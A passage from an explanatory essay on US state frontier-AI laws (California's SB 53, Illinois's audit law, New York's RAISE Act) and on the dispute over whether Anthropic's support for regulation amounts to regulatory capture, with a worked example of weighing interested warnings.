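Some of the other changes answered fair objections. The industry groups had asked for a definition closer to marginal risk, and the final version excludes information already public in much the same form. The committee had delayed audits until 2030 because few firms could carry them out. Dropping them altogether went against the California report, which had called outside assessment "essential".

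### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois under which developers would publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. Both states have since passed laws, but only Illinois requires the audits, which begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits.

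These audits could provide an independent account of what companies do, which California's law lacks. How much they reveal about catastrophic risk will depend on what the auditors examine. The audits that California dropped would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. A company could pass both checks without the auditor learning whether its model helps anyone make a weapon.

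New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline will bring warnings sooner but with fewer facts, since a company may not yet understand an incident after three days. California sensibly lets developers amend a report later.

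California's yearly incident summaries, due from January 2027, will combine the reports and leave out company names. If New York publishes figures too, readers may be unable to tell whether the two states are counting the same incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that companies and professionals often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, so a low count in the first few years could mean either that few incidents occurred or that many went unreported.

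Incident reports can show how models fail in use, which staged demonstrations cannot, but they will not measure uplift.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025, a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a technology investor advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups.

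Dario Amodei replied in a public statement that month. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. The first point is mostly right. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it is exempt from the costly duties.

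The record of SB 53 gives Sacks some support. According to the committee's July analysis, Anthropic had recently proposed the $100 million revenue threshold that staff added to the bill. Anthropic's test results were part of the evidence in the California report. In its letter supporting the bill, reprinted in the September analysis, the company wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. A law that requires what a company already does adds little to that company's costs but may be expensive for a rival.

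The same record counts against the idea that Anthropic was behind the law. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and the July analysis does not list Anthropic as a supporter, though the bill already contained the main safety duties. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act by then. In its letter, Anthropic also gives a public-interest reason for wanting its practices made compulsory: competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety.

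In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a much more ambitious plan: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Sacks repeated his accusation, calling the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that the idea serves Anthropic alone, but a rule can favour all the leading companies over newcomers.

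The plan deserves closer scrutiny than SB 53 did. A power to block training could stop a challenger from catching up, and using it would require reliable tests for which training is risky. A mandatory delay would probably slow the leading company most.

None of this establishes whether the danger is real. A company that gains from a warning might give it either way, so its warning is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain. As a hypothetical example, if a company would warn of a danger 90% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who thought the danger was 10% likely should then move to about 14%. If a disinterested expert would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, the warning multiplies the odds by 8, and the same person should move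 from 10% to about 47%.

Even Anthropic's warning is slight evidence of danger. It would be evidence against danger only if the company were more likely to warn when there was none, and Sacks offered no reason to think that. His accusation, if true, is a reason to ignore Anthropic's tone and check its results. A well-run trial with a control group produces the same result whoever benefits from it. Active Site's trial received money from a body set up by AI companies, and its main result was reassuring.

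The test applies to everyone in the dispute. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, and AI investors may lose money if regulation slows AI development. These interests don't make their claims about innovation false either.

SB 53 contains a partial remedy that neither side has emphasized. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models. As the September analysis describes it, the ban should cover companies that knowingly exaggerate the risk as well as those that play it down. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong. Anyone who believes Anthropic invents dangers to win regulation could take the evidence to California's attorney general.
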